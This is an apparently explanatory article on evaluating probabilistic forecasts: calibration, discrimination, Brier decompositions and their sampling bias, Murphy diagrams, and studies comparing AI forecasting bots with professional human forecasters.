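Some decisions involve no fixed threshold. An inspector who has time to visit 100 of 200 restaurants wants the 100 most likely to fail. The inspector would find 70 failures by using A's forecasts to rank the restaurants and 75 by using B's. Calibration is irrelevant here because the inspector uses only the order of the forecasts.

Calibration matters again once the inspector has to decide how many restaurants to visit. If a visit costs a fifth as much as a missed failure, every restaurant with a risk above 20% is worth visiting. All 200 restaurants meet that threshold, but an inspector who relied on B's numbers would stop at 100.

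In a simulation from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, the best forecasters for ranking cases were not always the best for deciding when to act. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) drew true probabilities between 0 and 50%, with an average of 12.5%, and built four forecasters from them. "Ideal" reports the true probability, "Under" halves it, "Over" doubles it, and "Jitter" adds random noise. The first three rank the cases identically, and Jitter ranks them less well. Their Brier scores are 0.100 for Ideal, 0.106 for Under, 0.108 for Jitter and 0.125 for Over. Over discriminates as well as this information allows, yet it scores worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, which would get 0.109. For users who act when the probability reaches about 20%, Jitter is a better guide than Under or Over, despite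 its poorer discrimination.

Even when only the ranking matters, the forecaster with the highest AUC isn't always the best one to use. Forecaster C, from the earlier comparison, was certain about 40 events and right every time, but had a lower AUC than B. An inspector with time for only 40 visits would find 40 failures using C's forecasts and about 30 using B's. With time for 100 visits, the inspector would find about 62 using C's and 75 using B's.

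### The Brier score as an average over users

There is a good argument that a single proper score already takes all these users into account. If L = 1, then C/L is the cost of protection, θ. A user's regret is how much more she pays than someone with perfect foresight. If the forecast is x and the event does not happen, every user with θ below x has wasted θ on protection. Adding up this waste over all values of θ from 0 to x gives x²/2. If the event does happen, every user with θ of x or more has lost 1 when she could have paid θ, so her regret is 1 − θ. Adding that up from x to 1 gives (1 − x)²/2. Doubling these results gives x² and (1 − x)², which are the Brier scores for the two outcomes.

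The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Murphy linked the score to this even spread in 1969, according to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015). Other proper scores weight users differently. The logarithmic score divides each user's regret by θ(1 − θ), so a user who acts at 1% counts about 25 times as much as one who acts at 50%. Percent correct puts all the weight on users who act at 50%.

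Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, proposed plotting the regret at every threshold and named the plot a Murphy diagram. Lower curves are better. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the score.

A's and B's curves cross at cost-loss ratios of 0.25 and 0.75. B's users pay less between those ratios, and A's users pay less from 0.1 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 0.9. Below 0.1 and above 0.9, they pay the same. The difference is greatest just above 0.1 and just below 0.9. Just above 0.1, A's user pays about 0.100L and B's about 0.175L. The area between the curves where A's users pay less equals the area where B's users pay less, so the Brier scores tie. The logarithmic score gives more weight to the outer ranges, where A does better, so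 A beat B on that score.

The case for a single score is strongest when the users are unknown. A public weather service can't ask every listener for a cost-loss ratio, but it can reasonably guess that the ratios are evenly spread. A single proper score also gives a definite ranking, whereas crossing curves do not. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which applies the method to forecasts of financial risk, concedes that the lack of a definite ranking can be a drawback when someone must choose, but it also notes that choosing any particular score is usually hard to justify.

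Training an AI forecaster also requires a single number as the reward, and the choice of score can affect the result. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained language models on the same kind of forecasting questions with five different proper scores, all of which reward honest probabilities in theory. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUC. The one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest expected calibration error.

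### Who gains and who loses

The reply to this argument is that no user is the average user. A forecast with a better score can help some users and hurt others, and the score doesn't show who is helped and who is hurt.

Loveday and colleagues studied thunderstorm forecasts for the tropical seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. Meteorologists edited automated probabilities by hand, which improved the Brier score, mainly through better calibration. They tended to cap the probability just below 30% wherever the Bureau of Meteorology's outlook was "thunderstorms possible" rather than "likely". The automated forecasts were generally too high, so the cap helped users who act at 30% or more. But it also left many forecasts at 28% or 29%, and users who act at thresholds from 22% to 29% were worse off than with the unedited forecasts, even though the overall Brier score had improved.

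The solar-flare forecasts show the same kind of conflict. Dimitriadis and colleagues find that Trinity College Dublin's forecasts were better for users who act at probabilities up to about 30%, and the Korean forecasts were better above that. Someone who would take precautions at a 10% chance of a flare should therefore have used Trinity's forecasts, even though their Brier score was slightly worse.

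Language models with similar scores can also differ in their value to particular users. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, had four inexpensive models forecast rain and the price of Bitcoin. On whether Bitcoin would rise by $100, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had almost the same Brier score (0.283 and 0.284) and expected calibration error (0.164 and 0.168). In cost-loss terms, a user with C/L of about 0.67 would have paid 0.059L less per question with Gemini, while one with C/L of about 0.37 would have paid 0.021L less with GPT-4o mini. Both models were poor forecasters on this question, scoring worse than a constant forecast of 50%. On a rain question, Gemini had a better Brier score than Qwen-Plus (0.232 against 0.252), but Qwen-Plus was more useful to users with thresholds below about 50%.

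Averaging over a narrower range of thresholds helps only if the range is right. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares two invented forecasters, Optimistic Omar and Pessimistic Penny, who predict how long until an event happens. Omar does better on average for users whose thresholds are up to six months, but Penny does better when the range extends to twelve.

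A bettor's threshold for acting changes with every question because it depends on the contract's price. A contract that costs 30 cents and pays $1 if an event happens is worth buying if the event's probability is above 30%. Suppose such events happen 40% of the time and a forecaster says 90%. A bettor who follows this forecast makes 10 cents per contract on average, although the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.49 and the market's is 0.25. A forecast that is less accurate than the market's can therefore still be profitable, at least for a bettor who buys the same number of contracts each time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports Brier score, calibration and market return separately for language models, on the ground that no single metric fully captures the quality of a forecast.

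Evaluators who use Murphy diagrams still need to separate calibration from discrimination. As Dimitriadis and colleagues acknowledge, the diagram gives a poor forecast a worse curve but can't diagnose what is wrong with it. Recalibration would solve the problem of B's user at C/L = 0.2, but she can't learn this from the height of the curve. A single score is a sensible default for training a model or ranking many forecasters. But when an evaluator knows at what probability people will act, the cost at that threshold should count for more than the average.

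### When one forecaster is better for everyone

The choice of threshold doesn't matter when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. The statistician David Blackwell worked out the conditions for this in the early 1950s. His order of informativeness is partial, as *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) explains, so for many pairs of sources, the better one depends on the decision.

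Calibrated forecasters with the same base rate range between two extremes. One always gives the base rate, as Ann does, and the other always says 0% or 100% and is always right. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) takes this pair from DeGroot and Fienberg, who called them the least and most refined forecasters.

Recalibrated B, who says 25% or 75%, is more informative than A in Blackwell's sense, because the random swaps described earlier, which economists call "garbling", turn his record into one like hers. Someone with B's forecasts can garble them and do as well as someone with A's, so they never have a reason to prefer A's. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) also proves the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second is a garbled version of the first.

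The same relation can be described as a mean-preserving spread. Suppose better information splits the questions on which A says 30% into nine tenths with a 25% risk and one tenth with a 75% risk. The average is still 30%, but the forecasts are more spread out. Splitting her 70% group into nine tenths at 75% and one tenth at 25% then gives recalibrated B's record. If one calibrated forecaster's probabilities are a mean-preserving spread of another's, they are at least as good for every user. Both forecasters must be calibrated, because A's stretched forecasts are also more spread out but contain no new information.

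Miscalibrated forecasts can be better for everyone than calibrated ones. Feng and colleagues imagine a place where it rains half the time. One forecaster says 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right. On the remaining days he says 49% when the true chance is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. He is slightly miscalibrated, but no user would do better with a calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

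Two calibrated forecasters with the same resolution can differ in usefulness. The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a paper on novices judging images of white blood cells, gives an example with two imaginary systems, here called D and E, that estimate the chance that an image shows a cancerous cell. D assigns 0% to a sixth of the images, 100% to another sixth, and 50% to the rest. E assigns about 21% to half of them and 79% to the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated and have a resolution of 1/12, so they also have the same Brier score.

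| Cost per image, in units of L | C/L = 0.25 | C/L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| D: 0%, 50%, 100% | 0.208 | 0.417 |
| E: 21%, 79% | 0.231 | 0.356 |

At C/L = 0.25, D's user saves money by leaving alone the images that are certainly harmless. E's user leaves alone half of the images, but about a fifth of those are cancerous. At C/L = 0.5, D's forecast of 50% gives no guidance on two thirds of the images, while E gives guidance on all of them. Neither system's forecasts are just the other's with noise added, so the better choice depends on the threshold. Resolution is a variance, so it doesn't show where the probabilities lie.

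For yes-or-no events, the supplement shows that comparing the two systems at every threshold is enough to answer Blackwell's question, even for decisions with more than two options. Feng and colleagues extend the comparison to miscalibrated forecasters by computing the largest advantage each has over the other in any decision with limited stakes. Their experiments also show that recalibration can harm some users. Temperature scaling, a common method that makes all of a model's forecasts more or less extreme by one fixed factor, left some user worse off by more than 0.05 on this measure in nearly half of the cases.

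Clear conflicts between forecasters may be less common than these examples suggest. Feng and colleagues compared 60 pairs of language-model forecasters and rarely found that one model was at least as good as the other for every decision. But in more than 80% of the pairs, one model was never worse than the other by more than 0.05. In the cost-loss model, a difference of 0.05 is worth at most 0.025L per question. That amount is small for a user with C/L = 0.5, but it is more than the 0.02L per question that a user with C/L = 0.02 would spend by always protecting herself.

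## What can go wrong when the components are estimated from real data?

Forecasters A and B each used only two numbers, and used each number 100 times, so it was easy to count how often the event followed each one. Real forecasters use many more numbers and often answer fewer questions. If 100 questions receive 100 different forecasts, every group contains a single question, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Murphy's formula then gives the maximum resolution and a calibration error equal to the whole Brier score, even for someone who picks numbers at random.

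Evaluators usually estimate the components by binning, which means grouping similar forecasts, such as all those between 60% and 70%, and comparing each group's average forecast with how often the events happened. The results then depend partly on where the evaluator sets the boundaries between groups.

### How the bins change the result

Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted reliability diagrams for 86 rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The three diagrams look drastically different, and the ten-bin diagram has a sharp spike near 25% caused by a bin with few forecasts. Merkle and Hartman found that rounding forecasts to the nearest 10% instead of the nearest 5% lowered both calibration error and resolution by about 0.02, on a scale where the Brier score runs from 0 to 2.

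Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster says 61% for events that happen 69% of the time, and equally often says 69% for events that happen 61% of the time. In a bin from 60% to 70%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 65%, so the calibration error appears to be zero. Narrow bins avoid this but contain few questions. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives an example with a small data set, where adding bins left half of them empty and two with a single case each.

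Binning also ignores differences between forecasts in the same bin, so the components may not add up to the Brier score. The discrepancy can be small. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, put ten years of daily temperature forecasts for Dresden into ten bins. The components added up to 0.0875, and the Brier score was 0.0868.

### Why a calibrated forecaster looks miscalibrated

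Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% on ten questions. The chance that exactly seven of the events happen is 27%. Otherwise, the observed frequency differs from 70%, and the squared gap counts as calibration error. Squaring makes every gap positive, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

If a bin has n questions and the true frequency is p, the observed frequency varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The bin's weight in the calibration error is n/N, where N is the total number of questions. Multiplying the two gives p(1 − p)/N, so the size of the bin drops out. For K bins in which p(1 − p) averages v,

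calibration error expected by chance = K × v / N

With 100 questions, ten bins and an average variance of 0.16, this is 10 × 0.16/100 = 0.016. B's probabilities were 15 percentage points off, which produced a calibration error of only 0.0225.

| Calibration error by chance (v = 0.16) | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 400 questions | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
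| 1,600 questions | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Chance also inflates resolution by a similar amount, because it pushes the observed frequencies away from the base rate. The observed base rate moves a little with them, which reduces the inflation by about b(1 − b)/N. If the base rate is 50%, resolution comes out about 0.0135 too high and uncertainty 0.0025 too low. Together these cancel the 0.016 error in reliability (0.016 − 0.0135 − 0.0025 = 0), so the Brier score is unbiased even though all three components are biased.

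The effects measured in studies of AI forecasting are sometimes no larger than this. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five ways of organizing several copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6, such as averaging independent forecasts or holding a debate, on 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With ten bins, calibration errors ranged from 0.013 to 0.026 and resolutions from 0.094 to 0.112. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a calibration error of about 0.015 on these questions, give or take 0.007, so even the highest of the five calibration errors is weak evidence of miscalibration.

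All five arrangements were tested on the same questions, so the bias is similar for each and mostly cancels when they are compared, but the noise cancels only partly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn that ten questions per bin are too few for stable estimates, but they still used these estimates to judge the predictions they had made in advance, and counted three as upheld.

The bias is a bigger problem when the groups being compared differ in size. Suppose that people working with an AI system answer 100 questions and people working alone answer 400, and that everyone is perfectly calibrated. With ten bins, the estimated calibration error would be about 0.016 for the AI group and 0.004 for the other. The AI group's resolution would also be inflated by more. The AI would therefore appear to have improved discrimination and worsened calibration when it had changed neither.

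### Subtracting the bias

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that no split of the score is completely unbiased, but they proposed a correction that removes most of the problem. It has three steps:

1. For each bin with n questions and k events, calculate k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)), which estimates p(1 − p). Skip bins with only one question.
2. Add up the results, divide by N, and subtract this amount from both calibration error and resolution.
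3. Add b(1 − b)/(N − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty.

For B, the amount to subtract is 0.0019, which lowers his calibration error from 0.0225 to 0.0206. His resolution falls from 0.0625 to 0.0619. A's calibration error falls from zero to −0.002. True calibration error can't be negative, but A's estimate is, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an error of about 0.002 on 200 questions and A's record happened to match her forecasts exactly. Ferro and Fricker suggest a modification to avoid negative values. But an evaluator who averages over many people should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros brings back some of the bias.

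The correction reduces bias but does not remove noise. Siegert simulated 100 trials of 250 forecasts each, from a forecaster whose true calibration error was 0.034. On average, the standard estimate was too high by 0.003 and the corrected one was too low by 0.001. Both estimates varied across trials with a standard deviation of about 0.012, four times the bias the correction was meant to fix.

### Letting the data choose the bins

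Dimitriadis and colleagues' method, CORP, replaces fixed bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting recalibrated probabilities that never fall as the forecasts rise. If a forecaster gives five events chances of 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%, and only the second, fourth and fifth happen, the recalibrated probabilities are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The middle two 50% values come from pooling the 30% and 40% forecasts, because the event given 30% happened and the one given 40% did not.

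1. Sort the forecasts and start with the outcomes themselves: 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
2. Look for a place where the sequence falls. Here it falls from 1 to 0 between the 30% and 40% forecasts.
3. Merge those two cases and give both their average, 0.5.
4. Repeat until the sequence never falls. The result here is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

The merged cases serve as bins, so the evaluator has no choices to make. Siegert's comparison of three scores then gives the components. The original forecasts score 0.166, the recalibrated ones 0.10, and a constant forecast of the 60% base rate 0.24. Calibration error is 0.166 − 0.10 = 0.066, and the equivalent of resolution is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. These components always add up exactly to the score, and neither can be negative.

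In one set of a European weather model's predictions for Niamey, CORP merged the forecasts between about 17% and 38% and assigned them all 12.5%, and merged those between about 40% and 81% and assigned them all 48%. The model's Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate, because its calibration error (0.066) was larger than its discrimination component (0.044).

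CORP diagrams can also show how far the line might stray by chance. To draw a "consistency band", the evaluator assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, simulates new outcomes from them many times, and marks the range containing, say, 90% of the resulting lines. Parts of the real line outside this band are evidence of miscalibration. The calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent.

CORP solves the problem of arbitrary bins but not that of small samples. In the five-question example, it replaced 10% with 0% and both 60% and 90% with 100%, and five questions are too little evidence for such certainty. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) warn that isotonic regression is prone to such overfitting, and they recalibrate with a straight line instead. A line can miss a curved pattern of errors, but it is more stable, and it allowed them to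 develop tests of whether two forecasters differ in calibration or in discrimination. Using these tests, they found that professional forecasters of US inflation discriminated significantly better than consumers did, although the two groups' overall scores often did not differ significantly. Another safeguard, recommended in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, is to fit the recalibration on one part of the data and measure the errors on the rest.

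### Resampling whole questions

The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval around a component. From a set of 100 questions, the evaluator draws 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the component. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval.

The evaluator should resample whole questions, keeping each question together with all of its forecasts from every person and every arm of the study. If 50 people forecast the same election, their errors all depend on one outcome, and a surprise result makes all of them look bad. Resampling individual forecasts would treat them as 50 separate pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow. If the results are also meant to apply to new people, the evaluator needs to resample people too.

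Resampling measures noise but does not remove bias. Each resample adds its own chance gaps to those already in the data, so an interval for calibration error tends to sit too high. This bias is much smaller in intervals for the difference between two arms with the same questions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov resampled questions to compare the Brier scores of their five arrangements, which ranged from 0.153 to 0.181. The 95% interval for the difference in score excluded zero for only three of the ten pairs, and for none once they allowed for making ten comparisons. They estimated that confirming the largest differences would take about 400 to 500 questions, and most of the others between 1,100 and 2,500.

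### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers usually report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of the calibration part of the Brier score. They sort forecasts into bins, take the absolute gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. B's ECE is 0.15, because both of his forecasts are 15 points off. ECE is easy to read, but because it doesn't square the gaps, you can't subtract it from a Brier score to find the resolution. It also doesn't measure discrimination, so Ann has an ECE of zero even though she gave the same forecast, the base rate, every day.

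Sampling bias is also more conspicuous in ECE. With 100 questions spread evenly over ten bins and a variance of 0.16, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.10. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with samples of 200 and the customary 15 equal-width bins. ECE was systematically large, and the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Using bins with equal numbers of cases gave more accurate estimates, as did a corrected estimator based on the same idea as Ferro and Fricker's.

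Their alternative adds equal-sized bins as long as the observed frequencies keep rising from bin to bin. They tested whether using each measure to choose among three recalibration methods would lead to the best one for each of ten classifiers. Using standard ECE led to the best method for three classifiers, and using their version did so for seven.

Without assumptions about how the true frequencies behave, any estimate of the squared version of ECE can be badly wrong, however large the sample. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adapts a proof of this. If every forecast is different, the evaluator never sees two outcomes for the same forecast, and must assume that similar forecasts have similar frequencies.

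Chatterjee and Barber use this assumption without bins. They sort the forecasts, multiply each one's error (outcome minus forecast) by its neighbor's, and average the products. Chance errors in neighboring outcomes are independent, so their products average out to zero, but any miscalibration the neighbors share stays in the average. B's events happen 15 points more often than he says in one group and 15 points less often in the other, so the products average 0.15² = 0.0225 in both. On average, this measure never exceeds the true squared calibration error, so it doesn't make calibrated forecasters look miscalibrated.

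### Easy discrimination between different kinds of question

A larger sample doesn't help if the questions are of very different kinds. Suppose 100 questions come from a group with a 10% base rate and another 100 from a group with a 90% base rate. A forecaster who knows only each question's group and that group's base rate forecasts 10% for every question in the first group and 90% for every question in the second. In the first group, 10 events happen and 90 don't; in the second, 90 happen and 10 don't. If each event that happens is paired with each that doesn't, her forecasts are in the right order for 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs, in the wrong order for 100, and tied for 1,800. Her AUC is (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90 overall but 0.5 within each group. Her resolution is 0.16 and her Brier score is 0.09.

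Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet where two islands have different climates and nobody can predict the weather. The forecasts for each island are random draws from its usual range of temperatures. When Hamill and Juras pooled the islands, the standard scores showed skill, and the apparent skill increased with the difference between the climates. When the climates differed enough, the forecasts scored as nearly perfect.

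The forecaster with an AUC of 0.90 cannot help someone who has to choose among the long shots. Her knowledge of the islands' climates would be useful to someone who had no idea which events were likely, but most users already know the difference between a long shot and a near certainty. An AI assistant could improve people's AUC by teaching them the base rate for each kind of question, or by helping them tell apart questions of the same kind. A pooled AUC cannot distinguish these two benefits.

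Pooling also affects how much each group counts toward the score. In another simulation, Hamill and Juras gave one island useless forecasts and the other good ones. When the event was much more common on the second island, the pooled score for yes-or-no forecasts was 0.50, close to that island's score of 0.53 and far from the average of the two. In 25 winters of real rain forecasts for the United States, the same score was about 0.42 when they pooled all locations and about 0.28 when they calculated it separately for six types of climate and averaged the results.

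Their main remedy is to score each group separately and then average the scores. They also suggest redefining the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere, for example by asking whether the temperature will exceed the local median. As a check, an evaluator can score a forecaster who knows only each group's base rate and confirm that the chosen measure shows no skill.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to equal numbers of political events and sports results. If 20% of the political events and 40% of the sports results happen, the pooled record looks perfectly calibrated, even though the forecaster is miscalibrated on both. A forecast-verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research center, warns that pooling can mask such variations. But splitting the data leaves fewer questions in each group and therefore more sampling bias, so the evaluator should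 choose a small number of groups in advance.

### Tournaments with daily updates

Murphy's formula also needs adapting when forecasts carry unequal weight, as they can in forecasting tournaments. Merkle and Hartman analyzed a US government tournament in which four forecasting systems each gave daily forecasts on 76 questions about world affairs. Questions stayed open for an average of 118 days, which produced 8,968 forecasts per system. If every forecast counted equally, the questions open longest would dominate the score, so the tournament averaged the daily scores within each question and then across questions. To match this, Merkle and Hartman replaced the number of forecasts in each bin of Murphy's formula with their total weight.

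Merkle and Hartman also had to decide which outcome counts as the event. "Will the president leave office?" and "Will the president stay in office?" are the same question, but switching between them changes the base rate and therefore the components. They randomly shuffled each question's answer options, repeated the calculation 100 times, and averaged the results. For yes-or-no questions, this makes the base rate about 50%, whatever the wording.

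| System | Calibration error | Resolution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.334 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.553 | 0.351 |

These figures use the scale from 0 to 2, and uncertainty is 0.769 for every system. The systems that discriminated better were worse calibrated. System 1 had the worst score, but it would have had the best after perfect recalibration.

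The gap in resolution between Systems 2 and 3 had a 90% interval of 0.003 to 0.050. This interval comes from shuffling the answer options, so it doesn't account for luck in which questions the organizers asked. This matters because 8,968 forecasts with only 76 outcomes contain far less information than forecasts on 8,968 separate questions would. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, with ten bins and a variance of 0.16, chance alone would produce a calibration error of 0.0002 for 8,968 separate questions, and 0.021 for 76 questions if each question's forecasts all stay in one bin.

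Even the 76 may overstate the evidence if several questions depend on the same war or election. Evaluators can allow for this by resampling related questions together. Merkle and Hartman's method also requires every system to forecast the same questions at the same times. If forecasters choose their own questions, evaluators need a statistical model that accounts for differences in question difficulty.

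### Designing a study of AI assistance

To find out which component an AI assistant changes, a study should give the same questions at the same time to people with and without the assistant. Otherwise, one group may get easier questions. The evaluator should also use the same bins, or another fixed method, for both groups, and the same number of forecasts from each group.

The number of questions matters more than the number of forecasts. *Foresight Arena* calculates that detecting a 0.02 difference in Brier score between an AI agent and the market takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting a 0.01 difference takes about four times as many. Few people will answer 350 questions, and one experiment on AI-assisted forecasting, discussed below, had only six. With six questions in three bins, a perfectly calibrated person would have a calibration error of about 0.08 by chance. Averaging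 over hundreds of participants would make this figure more precise but would not reduce its bias.

To avoid this problem, a study can give each person enough questions for a separate estimate, which is easier with medical images or past cases than with future events. Otherwise, it can analyze everyone together in a multilevel model, which estimates the assistant's average effect on calibration and on discrimination while allowing people and questions to differ. No model, however, can make six outcomes representative of future events in general. Pooling all the forecasts from one arm in a single reliability diagram is riskier than either approach, because the errors of people who are too bold and people who are too cautious can cancel out.

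The study should report the change in each component with an interval that reflects the choice of questions. Suppose the assistant lowers calibration error by 0.015, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.025, and raises resolution by 0.005, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.025. These results are good evidence that calibration improved, but they don't show that discrimination stayed the same, because the data are compatible with a gain in resolution larger than the gain in calibration.

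## Do AI forecasters trail the best humans in calibration or in discrimination?

Few comparisons of AI and human forecasters measure calibration and discrimination separately. The clearest early ones come from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Since mid-2024 it has run tournaments for "bots", programs that use language models to research and answer questions about future events. Metaculus also pays ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, to answer some of the same questions, and hides their forecasts from the bots.

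Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters using a head-to-head score. It divides the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the professionals gave to it, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the bots did worse. An average of −10 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 10% less probability than the professionals did (for example, 90% where the professionals gave 100%). The head-to-head score is the difference between two logarithmic scores, so it combines calibration and discrimination, as any proper score does.

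### The 2024 tournaments

In the third quarter of 2024, the median forecast of nine top bots scored −11.3 against the median of the professionals on 113 questions, with a 95% interval from −21.8 to −0.7. Metaculus found the bots worse at both calibration and discrimination. The bots overestimated how often events would happen, and events they gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time. The professionals were reasonably well calibrated, although the events in their top fifth of forecasts, which averaged 83%, happened 72% of the time. The bots' average forecast was 21 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that did not, compared with 36 points for the professionals.

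The bots were also inconsistent. For example, Metaculus asked for the probability that the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be above $1.5 trillion on a certain date, the probability that it would be above $2 trillion, and the probability that it would be between the two. The last two should add up to the first. On sets of questions like this, the professionals' sums were 2% too high on average and the bots' were 24% too high.

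In the fourth quarter, Metaculus's selection method picked a "team" of one bot, which a software engineer named Phil Godzin had built from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored −8.9, with an interval from −18.8 to 1. This time both sides looked well calibrated, and the gap was 26 points for the bot and 44 for the professionals. Metaculus attributed the professionals' greater accuracy to better discrimination, not better calibration. To improve the bot's calibration, Godzin had told the models in his prompt that they had been overconfident in the past and that only 35% of Metaculus questions end in a yes, and he discarded the two most extreme of every eight forecasts.

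Metaculus's conclusion is open to doubt because making forecasts more extreme widens the gap, and the professionals' forecasts were more extreme than the bot's. The lowest fifth of the professionals' forecasts averaged 2% and the highest fifth 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for the bot.

About a third of the questions ended in a yes, so the uncertainty was about 0.22. If the bot and the professionals were both perfectly calibrated, resolution equals the gap times the uncertainty, which gives roughly 0.058 for the bot and 0.098 for the professionals. If the professionals had instead known no more than the bot, and had only stretched its forecasts until the gap reached 44 points, their resolution would still have been 0.058, but they would have had a calibration error of about 0.028 and a worse score than the bot. Their score was better, so stretching alone is unlikely to explain their wider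 gap, though the difference in scores could be luck.

The possibility that the bot knew as much as the professionals but hedged its forecasts is harder to rule out. In that case, the events in its top fifth, to which it gave 76%, would have happened about 87% of the time. But each fifth held only 20 to 25 questions. Even if the bot were perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency in a group that small would often be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, so we can't tell from the calibration plot whether the bot was calibrated or hedged this much.

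The individual questions favor Metaculus's reading. One was whether Miami's lowest temperature in December would stay at or above the highest in Anchorage, Alaska. The bot gave this 12%, the professionals gave it 86%, and it happened. Hedging can't explain this gap, because a rule that raised the bot's 12% to 86% would do the same to all its other 12% forecasts. On another question, the bot gave Nvidia a 3% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of the year, after putting its value at $1.2 trillion when it was $3.6 trillion, while the professionals gave it 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot got the better score, but a forecaster who makes mistakes like that will sort questions badly in the long run. Discrimination was probably the larger part of the difference in late 2024. An AUC for each side would have tested this directly.

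### Near parity in 2026

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The drop in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean the bots got worse, because Metaculus had added multiple-choice and numeric questions, which were difficult for the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported a score of −32.9 on multiple-choice questions and −14.8 on yes-or-no questions.

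By spring 2026, the bots had nearly caught up with the professionals. On 99 questions, the median of ten top bots was slightly less accurate than the professionals, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. But when Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in a separate open contest, the Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. That contest had only about fifty questions, so the order of the top three is weak evidence of who is better.

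ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments), has produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it differed from the superforecasters, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values of 0.14 to 0.16. A high p-value shows only that the data can't establish a difference. The institute cautiously described its results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

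A week later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, also pointed out that these people had rarely updated their forecasts and had worked largely alone, although teams usually beat individuals. The objection about the date is a good one, because AI systems in 2026 answer different questions from those people answered in 2024. The institute therefore has to adjust for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable with time. It scheduled a new round of superforecasts for fall 2026.

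But the objection doesn't apply to Metaculus's spring tournament, where the bots still did nearly as well as the professionals. The professionals had three days for each question, could see and discuss each other's forecasts, and answered the same questions as the bots in the same period.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters receive a recent market price for each of these. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how many forecasters improve on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price they received, but the test uses the price from ten days later, when the forecasts were due. That later price was more accurate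 (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), so some of the 442 may have improved on the price they saw.

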